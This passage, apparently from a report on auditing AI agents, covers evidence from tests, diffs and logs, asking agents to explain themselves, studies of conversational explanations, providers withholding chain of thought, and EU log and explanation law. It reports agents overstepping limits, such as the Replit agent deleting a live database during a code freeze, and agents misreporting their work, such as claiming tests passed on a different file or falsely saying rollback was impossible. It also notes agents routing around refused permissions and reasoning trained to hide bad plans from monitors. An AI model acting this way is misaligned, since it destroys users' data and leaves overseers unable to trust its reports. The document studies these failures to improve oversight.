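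Part of the problem is that permission prompts can be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found such prompts in 31 of them. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what is in the file the command will run. When a user refuses a request, agents look for another way to reach the goal, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). This is useful if the user objected to the command, but not if they objected to the goal.

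### What tests, diffs and logs can establish

A test result, like other tool results, is better evidence than the agent's own account, because a test fails if the code is broken in a way the test covers. Software produces a diff, the list of lines added and removed, by comparing the files before and after, so it includes a change to a tracked file even if the agent never mentioned it. A complete log shows whether a command ran.

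Each kind of claim calls for different evidence:

| Claim in the report | Evidence to look for | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | A test run after the last edit, with its result | The tests may not cover the user's requirements |
| "I changed only the login page" | The diff | The agent may have changed something outside the project's files |
| "I pushed the changes" | The new code in the shared copy | The code may not work |
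| "The bug is fixed" | The action that first failed, repeated on the final code | Other inputs may still cause it |

A coding agent may report test results without saying that it changed the code after the tests. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program had produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered was different from every version it had run. The tests may well have succeeded on a different version. A developer can catch this mismatch by comparing the time of the last edit with the time of the last test, or by running the tests again.

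Tests also check only what their author thought of, and every silent defect in *Looks Fine to Me* passed the supplied checks. If the agent wrote the tests as well as the code, both may contain the same misunderstanding. A test based on the user's own request, like the equal charge and refund, avoids this problem.

Diffs become hard to read as they grow. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes across several files, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents produce. A diff also omits anything that didn't change the code. If an agent read a password file or deleted rows from a live database, the developer would have to check the log or the database to find out. Only 20% of those surveyed said they logged or audited agents' actions, compared with 56% who inspected diffs.

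Logs leave things out too. An entry for `python3 setup.py` shows that the command ran, but not what the script did to the user's files. The harness may also fail to save some steps, as SWE-agent did in the experiments on doctored records. And a developer who delegated the task to save time may not want to read 59 entries to check four claims.

Software can do some of that reading. Yang and colleagues built a detector that extracts the claims from a report and compares each one with the records of the work. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points more than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The researchers designed the detector around their own categories of error and also labelled the reports, so it may do less well on reports labelled by other people. The detector also works only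 from what the agent's session recorded. In the database case, a careful reader of the code could have found the discarded commands, but the user found the failure by restarting the server.

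## Asking an agent to explain what happened

Instead of reading a log, a user can ask an agent what the system did and why. An agent that answers such questions is a conversational intermediary, and the simplest kind is the agent that did the work. The user gets answers in plain language and can ask follow-up questions. But a model generates these answers when asked, so the user has to decide how much to believe them.

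### What the Replit agent told its user

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a service that writes software from plain-English requests. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent could change nothing without his permission. By his count, he had told it this eleven times in capital letters.

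Lemkin questioned the agent and posted screenshots of its replies. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent said it had and listed the instructions it had broken. When he asked why, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". He also asked it to score the damage, and it answered 95 out of 100.

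The agent also told him that it had "destroyed all database versions", so he couldn't recover the data with a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved version. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes his post about the rollback, which worked.

| What the agent told Lemkin | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the live database | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from it |
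| A rollback was impossible | False, since the rollback worked |
| It had "panicked" when its database queries came back empty | Only the agent's own replies |

The public accounts draw on Lemkin's screenshots and the two companies' statements, not on a published log of the agent's commands.

The agent may have been guessing about the rollback. SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. But Replit's public quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Lemkin couldn't tell from the reply whether the agent had looked anything up. He told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account.

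The claim about panic is harder to check. A log could show that the queries came back empty just before the deletion, but not that the empty results led to it. To test that, someone would have to rerun the session on a copy of the database, with and without the empty results. SaaStr nevertheless repeats the claim in its article. It also reports that the development and live versions of the app shared one database and that no software enforced the freeze, both of which Replit could confirm without asking the agent. Replit responded by separating the databases, giving the agent access to the documentation and starting work on a planning-only mode.

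The agent's answer was also less informative because Lemkin's question already mentioned the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze. A model could have written the admission from those details alone. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin had asked the agent to write an apology email the day before. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, calls forcing a model to admit a mistake "a really bad idea". If Lemkin had asked for every database command since the freeze began, with times and results, he could have compared the answer with a log.

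He was right to save the replies. According to the guide, a rollback also discards later parts of the conversation with the agent, so a user who restores the data before saving the replies may lose some of the evidence. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* also lists the conversation as part of each saved version.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes a similar, later case. A user posting as lifeof_jer reported that a Cursor coding agent had deleted a company's database and its backups with a single command in nine seconds. When the user asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had violated. This is one person's unverified account, but anyone with the rules and the command could check such a list, which they couldn't do with a claim about panic.

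### Four sources for one answer

The reliability of an explanation depends on where the intermediary gets its information. Suppose the buyer of the £31 train ticket asks, "Why did I get a ticket I can't refund?" Four different arrangements might produce these answers:

| Who answers | Source of the answer | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| The booking agent | Its own conversation | "The search agent told me to buy the £31 ticket." |
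| The orchestrator | Reports from the other agents | "The booking agent bought the cheapest ticket, as planned." |
| A separate agent that reads the log | The log entries, which it cites | "Entry 1 asks for a refundable ticket, but entry 2 doesn't. Entry 4 lists a refundable fare at £58." |
| A separate agent that reruns the system | The results of new runs | "With 'refundable' restored in entry 2, the system bought the £58 ticket in nine runs out of ten. Without it, it never did." |

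The booking agent's answer is true but can't explain the mistake, because the agent never received the word "refundable". It might also offer a reason, such as wanting to save the user money. The model writes its answer after the purchase, from the text of the conversation, so the answer may or may not reflect what led to the purchase. A different model could read the same conversation and give an equally plausible reason.

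Researchers could test whether the acting agent can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They would give both models the same conversation and ask each what the agent would have done if, say, the £31 fare had been missing. They would then run the changed conversation many times and compare the results with the predictions. If the agent's predictions were no more accurate than the other model's, there would be no reason to prefer the agent's explanation.

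The orchestrator has entries 1 and 2, so it could in principle find its own omission. If it only relays the other agents' self-reports to the user, it will repeat their mistakes and may drop their caveats.

The log reader gives a more useful answer because the user can open the entries it cites. But it can't establish that the omission caused the purchase, and it may have no stated reasons to report. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any of the model's reasoning text, and the typical passage was 40 characters long. A log reader asked why the agent did something in one of the other sessions would have to infer a reason or report that the log doesn't contain one.

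Only the rerunning agent tests the cause. Its answer doesn't explain why the orchestrator dropped the word, and finding out might take another round of reruns with a different form. The user also has to trust that the reruns happened and had the reported results, so the agent should include their logs with its answer. As with AGDebugger, someone has to replace the real payment service with a dummy before the reruns.

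### Questioning a classifier

Researchers first tested conversational explanations on systems simpler than agents. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (2022), Slack, Krishna and colleagues let people question a prediction model in ordinary English. One part of TalkToModel interprets the question, another constructs the explanation, and a third handles the conversation. The explanation comes from software following a defined method, not from the prediction model itself, so TalkToModel is more like the rerunning agent than like Replit's agent.

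In TalkToModel's evaluation, 73% of healthcare workers agreed they would use it over existing systems to understand a disease prediction model, and 85% of machine-learning professionals found it easier to use. These figures measure preference, and people can prefer an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions.

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people each judged ten loan applications with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. One group got no explanations. The other groups could all explore the same five kinds of computed explanation, such as which features of the application mattered most or the smallest change that would have reversed the advice.

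One of these groups used a dashboard. Two used a scripted chat with buttons, and one group's chat also compared the AI's reasons with the participant's own. The last group could type questions to a language-model agent built with AutoGen and GPT-4.

The researchers measured overreliance through cases where the participant was right at first and the AI then disagreed:

*Self-reliance* = (right first answers the person kept) / (right first answers the AI contradicted)

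A second score covers the opposite case, in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of those cases in which the person switched to the right answer. The averages were as follows:

| Explanations | Final accuracy | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 min |
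| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 min |
| Scripted chat with comparison | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 min |
| Language-model agent | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 min |

Every kind of explanation made people more likely to abandon a right answer. People who talked to the language-model agent did this significantly more often than those who used the dashboard. The difference between the dashboard and the scripted chats could be due to chance. Explanations also seemed to help people accept good advice, though only the plain scripted chat was significantly better than no explanation. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. A participant who always copied the AI would have scored 70%, which is higher than any group's average.

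Conversation didn't clearly improve understanding either. The researchers found no significant difference in understanding between the dashboard and the scripted chats, although they claim in the abstract that conversation helped. The group that used the language-model agent was significantly worse than the others at naming the features that most influenced the AI.

He and colleagues suggest that fluent explanations gave people an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which they overestimated how well they understood the system. This is an interpretation, though it fits the results. The researchers also later added the comparison with the language-model agent to their registered plan, and the self-reliance score is based on few decisions per person, since the AI was wrong on only three loans in ten. Still, the study should worry designers of intermediaries. People accepted wrong advice more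 often even though the explanations came from established methods, and an agent that explains another agent's log can also add errors of its own.

A smaller study found little difference between a chat and a good written guide. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, asked 42 people to predict bike rentals from conditions such as the weather and the time of day. Participants had help from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. It predicted, for instance, that strong winds would increase rentals. Everyone saw graphs of how each condition affected the model's predictions. Half could also ask a language-model assistant about the graphs, and the other half had written questions and answers.

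Participants practised on 16 examples with feedback, then answered questions about the model without the assistant or written guide. Those who had used the assistant correctly answered 50% of the questions about how the model worked and 34% of those about where it went wrong, compared with 47% and 31% for those who had used the guide. Both groups also predicted the number of rentals more accurately than the model, with average errors of about 101 for the assistant group and 98 for the guide group, compared with 121 for the model.

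The statistics Kruschel and colleagues published imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference in understanding that runs from about 9 points worse with the assistant to about 15 points better. That range is too wide to justify much confidence in their expectation that a much larger sample wouldn't substantially change the result. Participants also made only modest use of the help, and every group had some, so the study can't show whether either kind was useful. The researchers plan a larger study that includes a group without help.

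Both experiments involved single predictions, which are much simpler than the work of several agents. A conversation may help more when the alternative is reading 90 messages, but neither study tested that.

### Linking answers to the log

Developers have begun to build tools that connect explanations of agent transcripts to their evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich list several. Some graph the links between each claim in a session and its evidence, one lets users interactively extract evidence from a web agent's run, and another records the source of each claim as the agent writes it.

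The last approach has an advantage over searching the log afterwards. If an agent has to attach the tool result it is relying on when it writes "the fare is refundable", the user can see at once if the attachment is missing or irrelevant. A tool that looks for support later may find an entry that happens to fit, even if the agent never used it. A link made at the time of writing gives the user a specific entry to check, but it doesn't prove that the agent relied on that entry.

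Someone or something then has to judge whether the entry supports the claim, and models can be too generous. In the hand check by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, which covered only the harder claims, the model accepted 81% of the claims that the person found supported, but also 59% of the others. Its approval therefore carried little information:

*P*(model accepts | supported) / *P*(model accepts | unsupported) = 0.81 / 0.59 ≈ 1.4

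If a claim had a 50% chance of being supported, the model's approval would raise that chance only to about 58%. A stronger model might do better, but an agent that reads transcripts and checks its own citations this loosely would attach reassuring links to many false claims.

A citation can also point to the wrong kind of entry. In the ticket log, entry 7 supports the statement that the purchase succeeded, but the booking agent wrote it. The models that Dai and colleagues tested often mistook such narration for independent evidence. An intermediary could reduce this problem by using the harness's records, not the model's judgment, to label each citation with its source, such as "tool result" or "agent's message".

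Even accurate citations don't always help users much. In the Magentic-UI comparison, people with the citation design still missed about half of the wrong answers. Citations work best for a claim that one entry can settle, such as that a test ran, and are less useful for a claim about a whole run, such as "the agent searched thoroughly".

### Dialogues that must answer from a record

An older proposal, *Interrogating the Black Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves, 2021), restricts the answering system to a fixed vocabulary. It describes a formal dialogue between an "investigator" agent and a "suspect" agent. The suspect is a layer of software around the system under investigation that runs the system and describes the results in that vocabulary.

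The dialogue has three kinds of move. The investigator opens a topic, which specifies a set of inputs and the relevant descriptions. The suspect then asserts statements of the form ⟨*x*, *c*⟩, where *x* is an input and *c* is a description that applies to it. When the suspect has no more statements on the topic, both agents close the dialogue.

The paper's example is a film recommender that suggests ten films based on one the user names. The rule under investigation is that independent action films directed by women must lead to suggestions from at least ten genres, even though the training data contains few such films. The suspect makes ten statements about films directed by women, each describing the variety of the suggestions for one film as high, medium or low.

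The investigator then looks for conflicts. Two statements conflict if their inputs are similar but their descriptions differ:

⟨*x*₁, *c*₁⟩ conflicts with ⟨*x*₂, *c*₂⟩ if *x*₁ is similar to *x*₂ and *c*₁ ≠ *c*₂

Here, two inputs are similar if they involve the same user and films with similar keywords. Three of the ten statements don't conflict with any of the others, and a strict investigator would rely only on those. A more lenient investigator would also consider the four largest possible sets of mutually consistent statements. The statement that the second film produced high variety belongs to only one of the four sets, so it is weak evidence that the system treats such films consistently.

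This exchange is much narrower than Lemkin's. A suspect agent for the Replit case might have had a vocabulary limited to commands, times and results. It could have listed each command sent to the database, but it could not have claimed that it panicked, because its vocabulary would have had no term for panic.

The requirement to give every relevant statement is just as valuable. Suppose the buyer of the train ticket opened the topic "entries that mention whether a fare is refundable". The suspect would have to return entries 1 and 4 and then close the topic. Because the list is complete, the buyer could conclude that the orchestrator's message at entry 2 didn't mention whether the fare was refundable. In a free conversation, an agent that left out entry 2 might have overlooked it.

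However, the formal method requires its designers to choose the vocabulary and define similarity in advance, and a user who hasn't thought about refunds won't open that topic. The method describes what the system does, not why, and its guarantee of completeness covers only what the log contains. Aler Tubella and colleagues also allow a dialogue with one participant, in which an agent questions itself, so the format alone doesn't make the answers independent.

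The two approaches could work together, much as they do in TalkToModel. A language model would turn the user's question into a precise search, ordinary software would run it on the log, and the user would see the search and all the results. The model could still misinterpret the question, but the user would have a chance to notice.

### When an intermediary is worth the extra trust

An intermediary could save users the most effort by selecting which log entries they read. In a run of 90 messages, like Magentic-One's on the two US cities, pointing to the right three would spare them most of the reading. Plain language matters too, since a raw tool call means little to someone who doesn't program. Follow-up questions let users ask about something a fixed summary left out.

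A user who asks an agent to explain what happened has to trust what it selects as well as what it says. The user can catch a wrong statement fairly easily by following its link to the log, but has no link to follow for an entry the agent left out. The explaining agent may also miss the same things as the acting agent if both use the same model. And the developer writes the explaining agent's instructions, which the user normally can't see, so a company could have its agent play down the company's own mistakes.

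The extra risk is small if the user treats an answer as a suggestion about where to look. If the intermediary cites entry 2 and the error is elsewhere, the user loses a minute. The risk is greater when the user acts on the answer directly, as Lemkin might have done by giving up on the rollback. Before an irreversible decision, a user should check the answer against something the agent didn't write, such as the documentation or a trial restore on a copy.

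A claim that something didn't happen, such as "The agent never opened the password file", has no log entry to link to. The intermediary could instead show the search it ran, the period searched and the kinds of event the log records. If the log doesn't record file access, the search would find nothing even if the agent had opened the file.

Developers can also test an intermediary before users depend on it. They could plant a known error in a set of runs, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for human reviewers, and ask neutral and leading questions about each run. If the intermediary attributes the error to the booking agent when the user asks "Why did the booking agent ignore my request?", but to the orchestrator when the user asks "Where was my request lost?", it is relying more on the question's wording than on the log. The test should include runs without any error, to see whether the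 intermediary wrongly confirms one when a user accuses it.

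## What providers show users and what the law requires

An agent that explains a log can cite only the entries it can access, and the company running the model largely decides which ones. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withheld the raw chain of thought from developers who used their hosted models. One OpenAI service also encrypted the messages between agents. European law requires some companies to keep logs, but mainly for regulators and for the businesses that use the systems.

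### Reasoning text in the developer interfaces

Most companies that build agents access a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. They can't show users anything the API doesn't return.

According to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the API doesn't return raw reasoning. Developers can request a summary, though for the latest models OpenAI may first require their organization to verify its identity. The API also reports how many reasoning tokens a response used, and developers pay for these tokens even though they can't read them. In one example, 1,024 of a response's 1,186 output tokens were reasoning.

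As of August 2026, Google similarly charges developers for the model's full thoughts but gives them only summaries, according to its *Gemini thinking*. A version of *Gemini thinking* for a newer interface describes a list in which "thought steps" appear in order among the tool calls. Each thought step has an encrypted signature, but its summary may be empty. A developer might therefore learn that the model reasoned between two tool calls but not what it considered.

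Anthropic has the most detailed rules. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, as of November 2026, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. The newer models return no readable reasoning unless the developer asks for a summary. A different model writes that summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Asking the agent directly may not help, because several models can refuse to reveal their reasoning in the answer. These refusals are recorded under the category "reasoning_extraction".

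Some of Anthropic's models also write progress updates for the person watching, at most one before each tool call. An update might report that the agent has found an expired login token and is about to edit a file. The developer receives a shortened version of each update. If the developer has also requested reasoning summaries, the response doesn't mark which text is an update and which is a summary, even though only the update was written for an audience. The models write fewer updates during long chains of tool calls, when a user may need them most.

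A model can reason without returning a summary. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply on the company's behalf confirmed that o3, an older model, sometimes returned none. This happened particularly when the request included tools, as an agent's requests normally do. OpenAI had improved the process for GPT-5 models and planned to extend the fix to o3.

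All three companies can give developers encrypted reasoning to send back with the next request, so that the model can continue where it left off. Anthropic's version contains the full chain of thought, so a developer who keeps it has a complete copy that only Anthropic can read. This copy could be useful in a later investigation if Anthropic agreed to decrypt it.

The encryption also limits some experiments. On Anthropic's newest models, changing the instructions or an earlier message invalidates every reasoning block after the change, and the API may reject the request. An auditor therefore can't change one early line, keep the later reasoning as it was, and test whether the last step changes. The auditor can still edit a message and regenerate everything after it, as AGDebugger does.

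Anyone can download and run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and log their entire raw chain of thought, but people using a product built on them still see only what the operator displays. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* suggests returning the raw chain of thought unless the request excludes it. OpenAI adds that its hosted models won't offer this "for the time being".

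When Anthropic introduced extended thinking, it displayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw thinking text, partly because seeing how the model thinks makes its answers easier to check. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 4 models return summaries instead.

### Encrypted messages between agents

Reasoning is the part of a trace that users are least likely to see. Messages between agents are more useful for finding where a task went wrong, but OpenAI now hides some of those too.

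In the November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a main agent can create subagents, send them messages and combine their results, all on OpenAI's servers. The developer receives a record of each action, which includes the sender and recipient, but the message is encrypted. Reasoning summaries aren't available in this mode. The July version of *Multi-agent* already describes both limits.

In the train ticket example, the user's request included the word "refundable", but the orchestrator's message to the search agent did not. If that message were encrypted, the developer would know only that the orchestrator sent something. The developer could still tell from the fare search that the condition had disappeared, because the developer's own software has to carry out the search. But the log wouldn't show whether the orchestrator left the word out or the search agent received it and ignored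 it.

Some of the conversation remains readable. OpenAI's sample code prints the text subagents write, labelled with each agent's name. OpenAI also publishes the standard instructions it adds for every agent, which developers can't edit or remove. However, the service automatically condenses each agent's history separately when that history grows long. As with AutoGen's message filters, an agent may no longer have text that appears earlier in the log.

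A second OpenAI service, the Agents API, keeps better records. According to OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, as of October 2026, the live feed can omit the content of messages and doesn't provide a full transcript, but the developer can later open each subagent's saved history and look up which agent ran a given command. The record of each command has fields for its exact text, the folder in which it ran, its output, its duration and its exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. These records are good evidence of what the agents did. Messages between agents can be in plain or encrypted text, so the developer may not be able to read all of them.

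Even readable messages may be hard to follow. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that messages between agents may contain grammar or spacing errors, and suggests telling the agents that a human may read them. More usefully, it suggests telling agents that if an instruction file makes them stop or change course, they should link to the file, quote the relevant line and separate what the line requires from their own interpretation. The agent's explanation is still a self-report, but the user can open the file and check the quotation.

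The table summarizes what a developer can read in each case. Calls to the developer's own tools are readable in all of them.

| Interface | Raw chain of thought | Reasoning summary | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, one agent | No | On request | None |
| OpenAI, several agents on its Responses API | No | No | Encrypted, with sender and recipient visible |
| Anthropic, newer models | No | On request | Depends on the developer's framework |
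| Google's Gemini API | No | On request | Depends on the developer's framework |
| gpt-oss on the developer's own machines | Yes | Only if the developer makes one | Depends on the developer's framework |

Developers who plan for it can produce an exportable log of whatever they can read, but their users can't control what is saved.

### What consumer products display

People who use an app instead of an API depend on the display the company designed. TechCrunch's *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025) reports that ChatGPT began showing free and paid users more of the model's reasoning steps in February 2025. A spokesperson said the change would give users "more clarity and confidence" in the responses. More confidence is not necessarily an improvement, since participants in the last Magentic-UI study became more confident in wrong answers without catching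 more of them. OpenAI has long since replaced o3-mini, so the article describes an earlier version of the display, which may have changed.

According to OpenAI, users of its coding agent, Codex, can switch between the threads of active subagents and inspect each one while it runs. When many agents are working, Codex waits for all the results and then returns one combined response. That response may not show which subagent missed a bug, so a user who wants to know may have to open the threads.

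In 2025 Google replaced the raw thoughts of its Gemini models with summaries, and developers objected that they needed the originals to find faults. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* quotes the reply of Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind. He called the change "purely cosmetic" because it didn't affect the model's performance. He also said that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app, and that hiding them made the app cleaner. The Google team acknowledged that raw thoughts were valuable to developers, and presented the summaries as a first step towards giving them access to reasoning through the API.

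Kilpatrick was probably right that few users read the thoughts on an ordinary day, but that is a poor measure of the record's value. Few people read their insurance terms until they make a claim. An app could keep the screen just as clean by putting the thoughts behind a button.

Users of Claude Code have made similar complaints about its summarized reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one commenter objected to being unable to read the tokens they were paying for. Another wondered whether Anthropic wanted to prevent copying or to avoid responsibility for text that nobody had vetted. An outsider would find it hard to tell which explanation is right, and a few forum comments can't show how common these views are.

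### Why companies withhold the raw text

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* cited user experience, competitive advantage and the possibility of monitoring the model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour as reasons for hiding the chain of thought. OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. Its later guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, says that it shows only summaries "for safety". Anthropic's stated reason is "preventing misuse".

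Providers have a competitive reason to withhold a model's reasoning. A rival could collect the reasoning and train its own model on it, a practice known as distillation, and gain some of the benefit of expensive research for the price of an API subscription. Returning a summary or an empty field leaves less to copy. Competition is a reason to keep the text from the public, but a weaker reason to keep it from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

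Showing users a model's raw reasoning could be unsafe because the reasoning may contain dangerous information that the model decided to leave out of its answer. It might also contain private details from a document or another part of the conversation. A company can filter both out of a summary, but the filter could also remove an embarrassing mistake, and readers of the summary can't tell what was removed.

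The monitoring argument is that hiding the raw text reduces the pressure on the company to change how it reads. If users could see the text, they would complain when it was rude, confused or alarming, and the company would be tempted to train the model to write more presentable reasoning. A model trained this way might learn to omit the signs of a bad plan while still following it, and anyone monitoring its reasoning would lose their warning.

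This is a good reason not to train a model's reasoning to look nice, but a company could refrain from doing that and still publish the reasoning. That may be unrealistic for a company with millions of customers, and a separate summarizing model is a reasonable compromise because the company can make the summary polite without changing the original. The argument also assumes that the reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour, which experiments have to test.

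None of this justifies withholding everything. The ticket buyer needs to know that the orchestrator's message lacked a word, and could learn this without reading any agent's chain of thought. Messages between agents raise some of the same concerns about copying and private data, but they're also instructions from one part of a product to another. A company that hides them makes it harder for its customers to repair their systems. It could instead encrypt only the reasoning and let developers read the instructions.

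Companies can also open their records to selected outsiders, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But they choose when to do so, and they are unlikely to do it for an individual with a wrong ticket.

### Agents that belong to different companies

The travel service's orchestrator might send the fare search to one outside company's agent and the booking to another's. Agent2Agent, or A2A, is an open protocol for this kind of cooperation. Google announced it in April 2025 and later that year handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

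Each agent publishes an "agent card" with its name, its skills and the address where other agents can reach it. A client agent sends a message to a remote agent, which either replies directly or opens a task with its own identifier. The client can then follow the task's status, such as working, waiting for input, completed or failed. The results arrive as "artifacts", such as a document or a list of fares.

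The protocol's designers intended agents to cooperate without revealing their internal state, memory or tools. This lets two companies connect agents built with different frameworks without having to reveal their instructions or suppliers. But it also means that an auditor has only a record of what went into the remote agent and what came out.

That record can still be enough to reveal an error. If the orchestrator asks another company's search agent for the cheapest ticket, both companies can log the message in readable form. An auditor comparing it with the user's request would see that it left out "refundable". In this one respect, the travel service would be better off with an outside agent than with subagents on OpenAI's service, whose messages it couldn't read.

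A fault inside the remote agent is much harder to trace. Suppose the orchestrator does ask for a refundable fare, and the search company returns the £31 ticket marked as refundable. The travel service knows the answer was wrong, but it can't find out whether the agent misread a web page, relied on an old price list or passed the request to a third company that made the mistake. The task's status would be "completed" in each case. A shared trace identifier would help only someone who already had access to all the companies' logs.

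*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), published before A2A existed, discusses three remedies: identifiers that show which agent is acting and who is responsible for it, real-time monitoring of its activity, and logs of its inputs and outputs. With an identifier, the ticket buyer could find out which company to ask, and that company could then check its activity log. The paper also warns that such records could expose people's private lives and concentrate power in the companies that hold them. These measures would mostly help governments and affected companies, and an individual would still need permission to read the logs.

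*The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers only what companies publish about their agents in general, and many of its safety entries are blank. Complete entries would help people choose between products, but even those public disclosures wouldn't show a buyer what happened at a given moment during their ticket purchase.

### Who must keep logs under the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to record individual runs. These include AI used to select job applicants or judge whether someone qualifies for a loan, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. A service that buys train tickets would not normally count as high-risk.

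The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Someone who uses an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer, so the provisions on logs do not cover most ordinary users.

| Article | Duty | Who benefits directly |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically | Providers, deployers and authorities |
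| 13 | The provider must supply instructions that let the deployer interpret the system's output and, where relevant, its logs | Deployers |
| 14 | People must be able to oversee the system, override its output and stop it | The people whom the deployer assigns |
| 19 | The provider must keep the logs under its control, generally for at least six months | Providers and authorities |
| 26 | The deployer must do the same with the logs under its control, monitor the system, and tell people when it uses certain systems to make or support decisions about them | Deployers and, for the notice, affected people |
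| 86 | The deployer must explain certain decisions to the people they affect | Affected people |

Article 12 requires systems to log only events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its use. It doesn't mention chains of thought or messages between agents. Its most specific requirements apply to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A multi-agent system could arguably meet the general requirement without storing its agents' reasoning, though regulators might expect to see the agents' messages if they were needed to identify a risk.

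Under Article 21, the provider must give an authority access to the logs after a reasoned request, but no equivalent provision gives the same access to the person a decision is about.

Suppose an employer uses a team of agents to shortlist applicants. One agent reads each CV, another compares it with the job description and a third recommends whom to reject. The employer turns down an applicant because the first agent overlooked a qualification. The provider and the employer must keep the logs they control, and the employer must have told the applicant that it was using such a system. Someone at the employer with suitable training must have been able to overrule the agents.

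If the employer relied on the recommendation, the applicant can use Article 86 to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A good explanation would state which qualifications the employer had considered, so the applicant could notice that one was missing. But the employer writes the explanation, and the article gives the applicant no right to check it against the log.

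The EU has also delayed these duties, which were due to take effect from August 2026, by amending the Act shortly before then. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, including recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the duties to keep logs, but it depends on the same definition of high risk, so an applicant who relied on it before December 2027 would probably face an argument about whether it applied yet.

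For ordinary chatbots and agents, the Act mainly requires that people know they are dealing with an AI system. This helps users who thought they were writing to a person, but not users who want to reconstruct a failed task, because they already know they were using AI.

### Access under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 15 gives people the right to find out what personal data an organization holds about them and to receive a copy. The organization normally has a month to respond, which it can extend by two months for complex requests.

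The same article contains something closer to a right to an explanation. If an organization makes a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this phrase means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

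A mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her credit inadequate. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, how it had reached that result. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and easy to understand. The court suggested that a company might explain how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result.

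That suggestion resembles a counterfactual rerun in which the company changes a detail such as the person's income. This is more useful than a 90-message log to someone who wants to know why they were refused. The ruling also requires the explanation to cover what the company actually did with that person's data, so a fluent but general description of the system isn't enough.

But the court was concerned with giving people an understandable explanation, and it treated a complete account of the steps as a poor way to do that. A company could cite the ruling to justify sending a clear summary instead of its trace, and the person would then find it hard to detect mistakes in the summary. Under the ruling, however, a company can't withhold information, such as its agents' instructions, just by claiming that it contains trade secrets. It must give the information to the supervisory authority or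 a court, which decides how much the person may see.

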